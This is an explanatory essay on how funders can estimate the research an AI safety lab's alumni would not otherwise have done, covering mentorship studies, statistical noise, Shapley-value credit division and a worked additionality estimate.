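People whose mentors trained fewer than three students in total went on to train 37 per cent more students than expected. Among people whose mentors trained at least ten, those taught in the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more students than expected, and those taught late in it trained 31 per cent fewer. Relative to expectation, the early students therefore trained almost twice as many as the late ones (1.29 ÷ 0.69 = 1.87).

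A permanent difference between good and bad mentors can't explain the contrast between early and late students. Busy mentors may have had less time for each student later in their careers, just as a founder who worked every day with a lab's first five researchers may hardly know the fortieth. But Malmgren and colleagues point out that ambitious students may have preferred mentors whose careers were still rising. Either explanation is a reason for a lab to report results separately for its early and late hires.

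A mentor can look successful if a study includes only students who stay in research. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, which is based on 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They compared people from the largest quarter of research groups with people from the smallest quarter, and counted people as staying in academia if they trained at least one student within 25 years. In the 1990s, the share who stayed was 30 to 40 per cent lower for people from big groups. Among those who stayed, people from big groups trained more students and received more citations each year.

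An invented example shows how both can be true. A hundred people leave big groups, and 30 of them stay in research and write an average of 10 papers each. Another hundred leave small groups, and 45 of them stay and write an average of 8.

| | Papers per person who stayed | Papers per person trained |
|---|---|---|
| Big groups | 10 | 3.0 |
| Small groups | 8 | 3.6 |

If a lab reported only the first column, driving people out would improve its apparent record. Xing, Fan and colleagues' definition is too narrow for AI safety, since someone who did excellent research at a company for 25 years but never supervised a student would count as a dropout. Students also choose their groups, and those who choose a famous one may have different ambitions from those who don't.

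In the largest recent study of mentors' resources, *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), Zeng, Bu and colleagues analysed 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences and counted how often the students published in 6,847 highly cited journals. Students who published in these journals often during training tended to do so afterwards too. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.82 over the first five years after training and 0.79 over twenty, where 1 would mean that the students ranked in the same order both times.

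Selection alone could produce such a high correlation, so it doesn't prove that good training lasts. Zeng and colleagues say that they can't separate selection from training or from the advantages that early success brings. Early results also don't determine later ones. About a quarter of the students published nothing in these journals during training, but just over half of those students did so later.

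Zeng and colleagues also matched students with similar mentors and records and compared them. Those who published in the highly cited journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor. After training, the relationship reversed. Among people who published in these journals, a 10 percentage point higher share of papers written with the mentor was associated with a publication rate 4 per cent lower over the next five years and 2.3 per cent lower over twenty.

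Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, found something similar in more than 500,000 pairs from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. People who wrote a great deal with their mentors had less impact later, while those who worked with their mentors' other collaborators had more. The most successful moved a moderate distance from their mentors' topics, neither repeating the same research nor abandoning it. (This study included only scientists with at least 20 articles, so it leaves out most people who gave up early.)

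Neither study shows that working closely with a mentor does harm, because students who struggle to work alone may need more joint projects, and matching on published records can't adjust for that. The results are still a good reason not to measure training by the number of papers that junior staff write with senior colleagues. A more useful measure would be whether junior staff can choose a good question and finish a project without those colleagues by the time they leave.

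### Co-authors are not always mentors

A study with millions of records can still measure the wrong thing. In the preprint *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019) analysed 2.5 million pairs of junior and senior scientists. They treated scientists as junior for the first seven years after their first paper. They counted a senior scientist as a mentor if he or she wrote a paper with a junior scientist in the same discipline and at the same American institution.

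AlShebli and colleagues then compared juniors whose co-authors had been highly cited with similar juniors whose co-authors had been cited less. After the collaboration ended, the first group's papers received up to 36 per cent more citations. The researchers concluded that better mentors had caused the difference.

But writing a paper with someone doesn't necessarily involve teaching them. The senior scientist may have supplied a dataset, run one statistical test or put their name on the paper as head of the department. The matching accounted for discipline, gender, university rank, career length and the number and age of the mentors, but not for how good the junior scientist's work was before the collaboration, which is the most obvious source of selection. Well-known researchers can choose whom they work with, and presumably prefer promising people.

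AlShebli and colleagues also used this measure to argue that women in science might do better with male mentors, and suggested that institutions reconsider policies that encourage women to mentor women. A journal published a paper based on the preprint, but it was later retracted. An estimate for a lab should not use the 36 per cent figure. A lab could easily repeat the error by claiming to have mentored every junior co-author on its papers, including those who worked elsewhere and had little contact with the lab.

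### Rating organisations by their graduates' work

The closest precedent for judging a lab by its alumni comes from American schools, where researchers and state officials have rated teacher-training programmes by how much their graduates' pupils learn. The programme corresponds to the lab, the teacher to the alumnus, and the pupils' test scores to the alumnus's later work.

Ratings of teacher training programmes have had problems, even though these programmes should be much easier to assess than a lab. A large programme may produce hundreds of graduates a year, most of them do the same job, and their pupils take the same tests. Goldhaber and colleagues reported that differences between programmes fade as teachers gain experience, so a rating depends partly on how recently the graduates finished. Von Hippel and Bellows found that much of the apparent difference between programmes was noise.

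Chance alone can produce a ranking. Suppose 20 labs are equally good at training people, and each has 25 alumni. Alumni complete four evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of two, so each lab's average has a standard error of 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4. We should then expect a gap of about 1.5 evaluations between the highest and lowest lab averages. The top lab's alumni might average 4.75 and the bottom lab's 3.25. The top lab's director could truthfully report that its alumni complete 46 per cent more evaluations than the bottom lab's, even though both labs train people equally well.

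An evaluator can estimate how much of the variation is real by subtracting the part that chance would produce:

true variance between labs = observed variance − variance due to chance.

If the 20 averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the observed variance is 0.25. Chance accounts for 0.4² = 0.16 of that, or 64 per cent. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to a true standard deviation of 0.3 evaluations. Some of this remaining variation would still reflect which people each lab hired, because the calculation removes only chance variation.

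Asch and colleagues compared hospital residency programmes by how well their graduates' patients did. Like pupils' test scores, this measures what happens to the people the work is meant to help. An AI safety lab has no equivalent measure, since nobody can count the disasters its alumni prevented. The residency comparison also has a selection problem, because if the best medical students go to the best-known hospitals, their patients may do well for reasons unrelated to the residency.

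A group of funders could also copy Jacob and Lefgren, who studied near-misses for postdoctoral awards from the US National Institutes of Health. These awards suit regression discontinuity because reviewers score all applicants and the money runs out at some point on the list. But someone who misses an award may still do a postdoc with other funding, so the comparison measures what the award adds, which could be much less than the value of the postdoc itself.

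### A starting range for a lab

A funder can use very little of this evidence directly in an estimate. The table shows what they can use from each of the main studies.

| Evidence | What it measures | Use for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Arellano-Bover on experience at the largest firms | Extra wage growth from a year there rather than elsewhere | Basis for the middle of the range |
| Von Wachter and Bender on apprentices | Cost of having to leave | Warning about comparing leavers with stayers |
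| Groysberg and colleagues on star analysts | Performance lost in a move | Reason to check the next employer's resources |
| Malmgren and colleagues on mathematicians | Training and selection combined | None as a number |
| Zeng and colleagues on bioscience | Training and selection combined | None as a number |

A cautious starting assumption is that spending two years at a lab, instead of in another reasonable job, raises a person's later output by 0 to 10 per cent, with 5 per cent as the middle figure. The middle figure is twice the 2.5 percentage points that Arellano-Bover found for each year at the largest firms. The bottom of the range covers labs that teach no more than the other job would have. The top covers labs that teach more than a typical large firm, and Acemoglu and Pischke's argument that training can raise workers' output by more than it raises their wage. Early-career researchers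 at CERN expected a similar premium of 5 to 12 per cent, but that is only their opinion.

This range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval, and it applies to an average lab. It is based on the wages of Spanish men, most of whom were not researchers. A funder should replace it once there is a decent study of research organisations.

Without the lab, Ines would have completed four evaluations in three years. An increase of 5 to 10 per cent would add 0.2 to 0.4 evaluations. We had supposed that the lab added two, which is an increase of 50 per cent, five times the top of that range. A lab might have that effect on one person, but a funder should want strong evidence before believing that it has the same effect on the average hire.

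The adjustment formula for pooled results can combine the range with a lab's own evidence. Say that interviews and near-misses suggest an effect of 50 per cent, with a standard error of 30 points. Say also that labs' true effects are spread around 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. The lab's own evidence then gets a weight of 15² ÷ (15² + 30²) = 0.2, and

adjusted effect = (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 5) = 14 per cent.

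If better records reduced the standard error to 10 points, the weight would rise to 0.69 and the adjusted effect to 36 per cent. The adjusted effect also depends on the spread between labs, which nobody has measured. If that spread had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, the original evidence would raise the estimate only from 5 to about 6 per cent. The funder should therefore show the result for both a narrow and a wide spread.

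The range covers only how much more someone accomplishes in a career they would have had anyway. A funder can't learn from these studies how often a lab brings someone into AI safety who would otherwise have gone into finance, or how often its former staff start an organisation that would not otherwise exist. Those effects may be far larger, but a lab has to support any claim about them with its own evidence about alternatives and near-misses.

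The evidence is mixed on how long the effect lasts. Arellano-Bover still found a benefit at age 35, while the differences between teacher-training programmes faded. Over the five-year limit for a main estimate, a constant 5 per cent effect adds about three months' work per alumnus. If the effect shrinks steadily to zero over that period, it adds about six weeks.

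## Divide the credit among employers, mentors and training programmes

A lab's careful estimate of its own contribution can still mislead a funder, because a fellowship and a later employer may have made equally careful estimates about the same person. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) reported that in 2025 alumni of its training programmes moved to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Those employers will regard the alumni's next work as their own. Another programme may also have a claim, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's dataset had attended more than one fellowship.

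Marta, another invented researcher, spends three months on a fellowship and two years at an alignment lab, then five years at a government institute, where she completes 14 evaluations of AI models. If none of the three organisations had taken her on, she would have completed four in some other job, so together they added ten, if we ignore displacement. The fellowship, the lab and the institute could each claim all ten, and a funder who added up the claims in their annual reports would count 30.

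### Why honest claims can exceed the total

Joey, who worked at the non-profit Charity Science, compared this problem with an error at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate groups there estimated deaths from different diseases, and a staff member found that in one poorer country the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than the total number of deaths. That check required a figure for all deaths, and nobody has an equivalent total for AI safety research.

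Joey's main example is a donor who hears about effective giving from one charity, signs pledges with two more and gives $1,000 through a fourth. If each charity spent $500 on the programmes that reached this donor, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Credit for people's work can also be counted more than once. The two founders of Fortify Health believed the charity would not exist without Charity Science's support, so Charity Science could claim all of Fortify Health's impact, but so could the founders and perhaps the early donors. Joey wanted organisations to publish their methods, agree on a common one and let outsiders evaluate the results.

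One commenter replied that the individual claims could all be correct. Suppose Darren gives $1 million to good charities over his life because of Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income, and that he is the only person it ever persuades. The charities would have received $1 million less if Giving What We Can had not existed, if Darren had not existed, or if neither had existed. These are answers to three different questions, so the first two amounts need not add up to the third. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the same view with an example in which two people together save two lives when neither could have saved anyone alone, and argues that each should count both lives.

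Marta's case works the same way. The table shows how many extra evaluations she would have completed with each combination of organisations. In the row for the lab alone, for example, she skips the fellowship and later works somewhere other than the institute.

| Organisations involved | Extra evaluations |
|---|---|
| Fellowship | 1 |
| Lab | 3 |
| Institute | 2 |
| Fellowship and lab | 5 |
| Fellowship and institute | 3 |
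| Lab and institute | 7 |
| All three | 10 |

Each organisation's marginal contribution is the total minus what the other two would have achieved without it. That is 10 − 7 = 3 for the fellowship, 10 − 3 = 7 for the lab and 10 − 5 = 5 for the institute. All three figures are right, but they add up to 15. By the commenter's argument, then, the lab isn't exaggerating when it reports seven, but a funder who adds the three reports together will still count five more evaluations than were completed.

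The excess is usually smaller when organisations claim only a speed-up, as 80,000 Hours mostly did, because each then leaves room for the others.

### Two projects that cost $6 each

Another commenter on Joey's post described a case in which adding up matters a lot. GiveWell spends $6 researching charities, The Life You Can Save spends $6 publicising the research, and donors give $10 as a result. The donors would have given nothing if either the research or the publicity had been missing.

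If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor who pays for the publicity turns $6 into $10, and should look at the marginal contribution. A donor who has to pay for both the research and the publicity should look at the joint result, which turns $12 into $10, and would do better to give the money straight to the charities.

The choice is harder if GiveWell will do the research only when it expects somebody to publicise it. Paying for the publicity then causes GiveWell to spend another $6, and a further commenter pointed out that the right choice depends on where that money comes from. If it comes from someone who would otherwise have wasted it, the charities still gain $10 from the first donor's $6. If it comes from someone who would have given it to the same charities, the charities gain only $4. If GiveWell takes it from another research project that would have raised $9, the charities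 gain $1.

A funder of research faces the same choice. Suppose we measure cost by the number of evaluations the same money would produce elsewhere, and Marta's fellowship cost two, the lab five and the institute four. Each organisation's marginal contribution exceeds its cost (3 against 2, 7 against 5 and 5 against 4), but together they cost 11 and produced 10 evaluations.

If the government is going to run the institute anyway and the fellowship already has its money, a funder should support the lab, because the funder gains seven evaluations for the price of five. A foundation that pays for all three should look for something better to fund. The commenter who gave the $6 example suggested that a fund with many overlapping grants should perhaps estimate what its whole portfolio achieves instead of calculating a ratio for each grant. The commenter also thought that two organisations are seldom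 both completely necessary, since without GiveWell, The Life You Can Save would have found another use for its $6.

### The Shapley value

A funder does need the shares to add up for some purposes, such as dividing a prize for past work or publishing a total for a whole field. The best-known rule for this, from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, gives each contributor the average value they add across all the orders in which contributors could join.

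Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate the idea with a farmer who wants to move a rock that is too heavy for one person. She calls her wife, and they move it together. The farmer achieved nothing until her wife arrived, but that doesn't make the wife a better worker. If we average each person's contribution over both orders of arrival, each gets half the credit.

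Three organisations can join in six possible orders. If the lab joins first, it adds three evaluations. If the fellowship joins next, it adds two, bringing the total to five. The institute then adds five, bringing the total to ten.

| Order of joining | Fellowship | Lab | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, lab, institute | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fellowship, institute, lab | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Lab, fellowship, institute | 2 | 3 | 5 |
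| Lab, institute, fellowship | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Institute, fellowship, lab | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Institute, lab, fellowship | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.83** | **4.83** | **3.33** |

Every row adds up to ten, so the averages do too. Marta actually attended the fellowship first, and most of these orders could never have happened. Averaging over them prevents an organisation from gaining or losing credit because of when it entered her career. Otherwise the institute could treat her earlier training as background and claim credit for everything that followed.

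In symbols, if there are n contributors and v(S) is the value that a group S would produce, contributor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of contributors in the group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For the lab, this gives

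(1/3 × 3) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/3 × 7) = 4.83.

A quicker calculation gives the same answer and makes the rule easier to understand. Each organisation keeps credit for what it would have achieved alone, and organisations that achieve more in combination split the extra equally. Alone, the three would have added 1, 3 and 2 evaluations. The fellowship and the lab produce one more together than separately, the lab and the institute produce two more, and the fellowship and the institute produce none. That accounts for nine evaluations, so the tenth needed all three organisations. The lab therefore gets 3 + ½ + 1 + ⅓ = 4.83.

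### Who is on the list?

Marta could reasonably object that she did the evaluations but has no share. If we add her as a fourth contributor and assume the organisations could not have replaced her, every gain in the earlier table also depends on her, so she gets an equal share of each one.

Marta's mentor at the lab might also deserve a share. Suppose neither the lab nor the mentor would have had any effect on her without the other. The last column lists the lab and the mentor separately and again leaves Marta out.

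| Contributor | Organisations only | With Marta | With the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 1.83 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Lab | 4.83 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Institute | 3.33 | 1.92 | 2.92 |
| Marta | | 4.25 | |
| Mentor | | | 2.75 |

Marta receives credit for 4.25 of the ten extra evaluations, on top of the four she would have completed anyway. This is the most she could receive under these figures, because it assumes that she was irreplaceable. If the organisations could have achieved half as much in every combination with the next-best candidate, her share would fall to about 2.1 and the lab's would rise to 3.8. If they could have achieved all of it with somebody else, she would get no credit for the extra evaluations and the original shares would apply again.

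In *Shapley values*, Sempere considers a job worth 100 units with several equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. With one applicant, the employer and the applicant each get 50 units of credit. With three, the employer gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3. Sempere gives the employer 85.7 with seven applicants, but that is the figure for six, and the correct figure for seven is 87.5. When good applicants are plentiful, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job, and the fellowship or lab that trained the successful applicant can claim even less. The assumption of plentiful applicants fits the evidence that junior research posts attract far more applicants than they can take.

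Listing the mentor separately raises the combined share of the lab and the mentor from 4.83 to 5.5, although neither has done anything different. Sempere found a larger effect in a hypothetical vaccination campaign. An Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of its ten million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity is credited with 250,000 of the 500,000 extra vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is credited with about 45,000, and its cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

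A lab could exploit this by listing its mentors, managers and operations staff as separate claimants. An evaluator should settle the list of claimants before calculating anything, and treat every organisation the same way. For most purposes, the simplest list has one entry for each employer or programme and includes mentors under whichever organisation paid for their time. If a mentor volunteers for a fellowship while working at a lab, both organisations could say they supplied the mentor's hours, so they should agree in advance which of them will count those hours.

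### The case for dividing credit this way

Sempere would use the rule for more than prizes. He argues that people and organisations should choose what to do by trying to increase their Shapley value instead of their marginal contribution, though he admits his enthusiasm is "on the verge of partisanship".

He imagines twenty people who can either work together on a project that is worth 100 and needs all of them, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. Each person's marginal contribution to the joint project is 100, so people who compare that with 10 will all join it and produce 100 in total, when they could have produced 200 by working separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who use Shapley values to decide will work separately. AI safety organisations could likewise produce less in total if they all prefer joint projects for which each can claim the full result.

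The rule also avoids the opposite error of assigning too little credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and since either would have done so without the other, each man's marginal contribution was zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Similarly, if two fellowships are equally good and either would have been enough to bring someone into the field, the staff of each could correctly report that their programme made no difference. A funder who closed both programmes because of these reports would lose the researcher.

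The same reasoning applies to harm. Sempere supposes that ten people independently copy GPT-2, an early language model, and release it freely, and that the first release does all the damage. None of the ten made any difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway. With the Shapley value, each is still responsible for a tenth of the damage. Mechanize's founders would likewise share responsibility for any harm, even if someone else would have sold AI companies similar training environments.

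The division of credit also depends on what contributors would otherwise have done. In another of Sempere's examples, a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets and a foundation adds $400,000, which it would otherwise have spent half as effectively. The charity's marginal contribution is $1.2 million and the foundation's is $400,000, which add up to more than the $1.4 million of benefit. Their Shapley values, $1.1 million and $300,000, add up to exactly $1.4 million. Similarly, a lab could claim some credit for attracting another funder's money, but none if the funder would otherwise have spent it just as well.

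Sempere's more formal argument is that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who are interchangeable get equal shares. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing. And if two pieces of work are independent, each contributor's credit for both together is the sum of their credit for each piece. Without the third condition, an equal split would also qualify. These are attractive properties for a rule that divides credit, but none of them concerns whether following the rule leads to good decisions.

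### When the Shapley value gives bad advice

Suppose that nineteen of Sempere's twenty people have already committed to the joint project. The last person would add 100 by joining or 10 by working alone, so they should join. If they instead compared their Shapley value of 5 with the 10 they could add alone, they would stay out and nearly all the value would be lost. The same mistake could hurt Marta's lab. Its Shapley value is 4.83 and its cost is 5, so a funder who relied on the Shapley value would reject it even if the fellowship and the institute already had their money, and the field would lose seven evaluations to save five.

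Defenders of the rule reply that this misuses it, because once the nineteen have committed, their decisions should be treated as fixed and the calculation should include only the person who still has a choice. With one contributor, the Shapley value equals the marginal contribution, so the defenders avoid the mistake by agreeing with the critics about what the last person should do.

A better defence is that few commitments in philanthropy are permanent. If a large foundation always waits to see what others will fund and then covers the rest, the others may learn to fund less next year. A foundation that treated the others' plans as fixed would overestimate what its own money achieved. It could correct for this by predicting how they will respond, which an estimate of its marginal contribution should include anyway.

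The philosophical objection goes back to Parfit (1984). *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* rejects what Parfit called the share-of-the-total view, on which each participant in a joint effort produces a fraction of the result. Parfit thought we should instead judge an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives. But he also thought an act could be wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together did harm, even if it made no difference by itself. He would therefore not excuse the ten people who copied GPT-2 merely because each was unnecessary.

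Giving credit to people who were unnecessary can also waste money. In the discussion of Joey's post, someone imagined 100 organisations campaigning for a policy, any 50 of which would have been enough. If all 100 are equally important, each has a Shapley value of 1 per cent of the result. A donor who pays for one of them on that basis achieves nothing, since the other 99 would have succeeded anyway. Fifty of them could close without losing the policy, but it would fail if one more closed, so a funder has to consider the whole group as well as each member.

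Suppose the two equally good fellowships bring in a researcher who completes four evaluations, and each fellowship costs the equivalent of one evaluation. The best choice is to fund one fellowship and save the cost of the other. Shapley values would lead a funder to support both, since each fellowship has a value of two and so seems worth twice its cost. Marginal contributions would lead the funder to support neither, since each is zero. To get the right answer, the funder has to compare the results of funding zero, one and two fellowships.

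### Results that come all at once

Even an evaluator who accepts the rule may not have the information to use it. For Marta's three organisations we needed seven figures, and only the result for all three together relates directly to what happened. Four contributors require 15 figures and ten require 1,023. Sempere has built an online calculator, but the evaluator still has to estimate how careers would have gone with only some of the contributors.

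Côté and Steuwer think this lack of information is most serious when benefits arrive suddenly. They criticise charity evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. This assumption works well for bed nets, since each extra net protects roughly as many people as the one before, but it fails for campaigns against harmful customs such as footbinding. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once enough families had given it up. Before that point, each family that stopped seemed to achieve almost nothing.

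In principle, the Shapley value could share the final success among everyone who helped, but calculating it requires knowing what every smaller group of them would have achieved, and so where the turning point was. Côté and Steuwer point out that the turning point is sometimes known. For example, an engineer can say how much a water treatment plant will cost before it treats any water. But in most social campaigns, nobody can say in advance how many people have to change their minds.

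New organisations are a similar case, since half a founding team may produce nothing. Suppose four researchers start an organisation, two from the same lab and two from different employers. If the organisation needed all four founders, the lab and the two employers were each indispensable, and each gets a third of the credit. If any three founders would have been enough, the lab gets two-thirds and the two employers get a sixth each. The lab's share therefore depends on how many founders were needed, which the founders themselves may not know.

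Côté and Steuwer don't conclude that funders should ignore organisations whose results are hard to measure. If a method works well for one kind of project and badly for another, we learn little from a low score for the second kind. They add that some programmes may reliably score higher than others even when the estimates of their Shapley values are unreliable. In Marta's case, the lab deserves more credit than the fellowship under almost any plausible change to the figures, even though nobody could defend 4.83 to two decimal places.

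Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, also accepts that the rule is a compromise. He outlines an impossibility theorem, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, which says that every method of dividing credit has some unsatisfactory feature. The choice of method should therefore depend on which defects matter least for the purpose. The risk of rewarding an unnecessary contributor is tolerable when sharing a prize, where it is useful for the shares to add up, but it is a serious fault when deciding where to put the next grant.

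### Simpler rules and what they reward

An evaluator who can't fill in all seven figures can still divide the credit in other ways.

| Rule | Fellowship | Lab | Institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 4.83 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Marginal contributions, scaled to add up to ten | 2 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
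| Time served | 0.34 | 2.76 | 6.90 | 10 |

Scaling down the marginal contributions gives almost the same answer as the Shapley value here and needs only four of the seven figures. It fails when contributors can replace one another. For example, Newton and Leibniz each made a marginal contribution of zero to calculus, so scaling can't give either of them a share. Equal shares need no figures, but they reward organisations for any connection with a successful person, even one as slight as inviting Marta to give a single talk.

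One way to divide the credit is by time served. Marta spent three months at the fellowship, two years at the lab and five at the institute. A lab can check these dates against payroll records, and they would be hard to dispute. But the rule rewards employers for keeping people, whether or not those people learn anything. If the lab had kept her for four years instead of two, its share would have risen from 28 to 43 per cent, even if she had learned nothing in the last two. A short fellowship that changed the direction of someone's career would get almost no credit. The current employer's share also grows each year, so a lab's credit for work already finished would keep shrinking unless everyone agreed on a closing date.

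Some organisations agree in advance on a fixed amount that each may claim. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that Giving What We Can causes about $15,000 in extra donations to highly effective charities for each person who pledges to give away 10 per cent of their income. Partner organisations also recruit people to take the pledge, so a partner and Giving What We Can could both claim the full $15,000. Whitfield recommended that whoever brings in the pledge claim $10,000, and that Giving What We Can claim the other $5,000, spread over the life of the pledge, for helping the person keep it.

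Whitfield reserved the $5,000 because people need support after they sign. Whitfield thought that they would give less if Giving What We Can closed, and that crediting the whole $15,000 to recruitment would ignore the cost of supporting them. The two-to-one split was an informed but subjective judgement. Whitfield chose it because it was easy to use and would give recruiters and funders the right incentives, but did not claim that it was technically correct.

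A fellowship, a lab and an employer could make a similar agreement about each researcher who passes through all three. This would reward the fellowship for bringing people in and the employer for continuing to develop them. But a fixed amount gives the same credit for a poor researcher as for an excellent one, so organisations have a reason to recruit as many people as possible and little reason to choose them carefully. The amounts also go out of date. Giving What We Can's previous estimate for the same pledge was $24,000, and anyone who still used it would now be claiming 60 per cent too much. The parties should review the amounts whenever new evidence arrives.

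Giving What We Can doesn't always divide credit. If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Whitfield counts the whole gift, because Giving What We Can should be willing to put in as much effort as the whole gift deserves, given that GiveWell exists. Whitfield acknowledges some readers would prefer percentages that add up to 100. Using a fixed split in one case and the full amount in the other is reasonable as long as nobody adds the full amounts together.

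The evaluation also deals with double counting over time. Giving What We Can could count all of a person's expected donations in the year they sign the pledge, or count each donation in the year they make it. Adding the two totals would count the same donations twice, so Whitfield averages them. A lab should likewise avoid claiming an alumnus's expected work in the year they leave and then claiming the same work again as they finish it.

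**Football's solidarity payments.** Professional football compensates clubs for training players who have since left. When a club buys a player who is still under contract elsewhere, FIFA, the sport's world governing body, requires the buying club to distribute 5 per cent of the fee among the clubs that trained the player between the ages of 12 and 23. A club receives 0.25 per cent of the fee for each season it trained the player up to the age of 15, and 0.5 per cent for each later season. On a €10 million transfer, a club that trained the player for four seasons from the age of 12 would receive €100,000, and one that did so for four seasons from the age of 16 would receive €200,000.

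National associations record where players were registered, and the shares follow from the dates, so no one has to estimate how good a player would have been without each club. The rule gives small clubs a reason to train players they can't keep, which addresses the problem Becker described for general training. But a club earns the same whether it taught a player a great deal or just spotted a talented child, and it earns nothing from good players who move only when their contracts expire. It also earns most from players who go to the richest buyers.

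AI safety organisations don't pay transfer fees for researchers, but a funder could set aside 5 per cent of each grant to a new organisation for its founders' previous employers. Resolution raised $160 million, so the share would be $8 million. Some of it would go to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where Irving used to work, and neither company needs a charitable grant to train its staff. A funder who tried this would do better to limit the payments to non-profits and universities.

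Organisations have to adopt the same rule together, whichever one they choose. Sempere gives the example of a life that can be saved only if four contributors each spend $5,000. All four can claim full credit for the life and report a cost of $5,000. If one switches to the Shapley value, it has to report $20,000 per life, and a careless donor will conclude that it has become four times less effective. Similarly, a lab that reports only its share of the credit would look worse than a lab that claims all of it, unless funders require both to use the same method.

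### Discounting the same work twice

Multiplying the lab's marginal contribution by its share of the credit gives a meaningless figure, though a cautious evaluator may think it the safest method. The lab's marginal contribution is seven evaluations and its Shapley share is 48 per cent, so the result is 3.4 evaluations, which is lower than both the marginal contribution and the Shapley value of 4.83.

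The mistake is easiest to see if all three organisations make it.

| Organisation | Marginal contribution | Share of the credit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 3 | 18.3% | 0.55 |
| Lab | 7 | 48.3% | 3.38 |
| Institute | 5 | 33.3% | 1.67 |
| **Total** | **15** | **100%** | **5.60** |

The three organisations together added ten evaluations, but multiplying each organisation's marginal contribution by its share of the credit accounts for only 5.6 of them. The total is too low because this calculation allows for the other organisations' help twice. The lab's marginal contribution already excludes the three evaluations that the fellowship and the institute would have produced without it, and its share of the credit allows for their help again. The share should be applied only to the ten evaluations that all three added, which gives the lab 48.3 per cent of 10, or 4.83.

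The ten evaluations already exclude the four that Marta would have completed without any of the organisations. The correct order is to make this subtraction and the one for displacement first, then divide what remains.

The same error can occur when a lab reports a speed-up. Oskar completed 20 evaluations, and the lab that brought his start forward by a year contributed two of them. A funder deciding whether to support that lab should use two, provided the lab has correctly estimated that he would otherwise have started a year later with the same fellowship and mentor. That estimate already includes the help of the fellowship and the mentor, so the funder should not divide the two evaluations by three because they also have claims. Before applying any share of the credit, the funder should ask what the lab assumed the other claimants would have done without it.

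## Work one estimate from start to finish

Suppose a lab has 40 former staff, and a funder wants to know how much AI safety research happened because they had worked there. The estimate covers the five years after each person left and measures research in researcher-years. The inputs are illustrative, so only the method would carry over to a real lab.

### The main estimate

At the five-year follow-up, the lab knows that 24 of the 40 work in the field and 8 don't. It can't find the other 8, so between 24 and 32 are in the field. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everyone in the field has worked there for all five years and that nobody else did any safety research. Gross later work is then 120 to 160 researcher-years. (With a full record, an evaluator would add up the dates of each job instead.)

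The lab also looked up 40 applicants it had almost hired and found half of them in the field. If the leavers would have done as well as these applicants without the lab, 20 of them would have been in the field anyway. The lab therefore added 4 to 12 people, who did 20 to 60 researcher-years of work. This estimate is probably a little high, because the lab had reasons to prefer the people it hired.

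Some of these people took jobs that others would have filled. Hiring managers' answers suggest that the field lost about half as much work from the other candidates as it gained from the alumni, leaving a net gain of 10 to 30 researcher-years.

The lab also helped the 20 people who would have been in the field anyway. It got them there half a year sooner, which adds 10 researcher-years, halved to 5 for displacement as before. It made their work 10 per cent better too, which adds another 10 researcher-years (20 people × 5 years × 10 per cent). We don't halve this gain, because they would have held these jobs with or without the lab.

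| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gross later work | 120 | 160 |
| Less the 20 people who would have been in the field anyway | −100 | −100 |
| Work of the additional people | 20 | 60 |
| After halving for displacement | 10 | 30 |
| Half-year speed-up, also halved | +5 | +5 |
| Better work by the other 20 | +10 | +10 |
| **Marginal contribution** | **25** | **45** |

The lab's marginal contribution is M = G − A − D, where G is the gross figure, A is the work that would have happened without the lab, and D is displacement. Counting the better work raises G to between 130 and 170. Without the lab, the 20 people would have worked for four and a half years each, so A is 90 person-years. D is 15 to 35. The low values of G and D give an M of 25 and the high values give 45, which is between roughly a fifth and just over a quarter of G.

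British officials have used a similar method for public spending. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) treats an effect as additional if a project makes something happen on a larger scale, earlier or to a higher standard. These three kinds of effect correspond to the lab's extra people, its speed-up and its better work. In one of the guide's examples, 40 people take a computer course and 8 would have taken a comparable course anyway, so the net effect is 32 trainees, or 80 per cent of the gross figure. The lab's percentage is much lower, partly because the example assumes the course takes no students from other providers.

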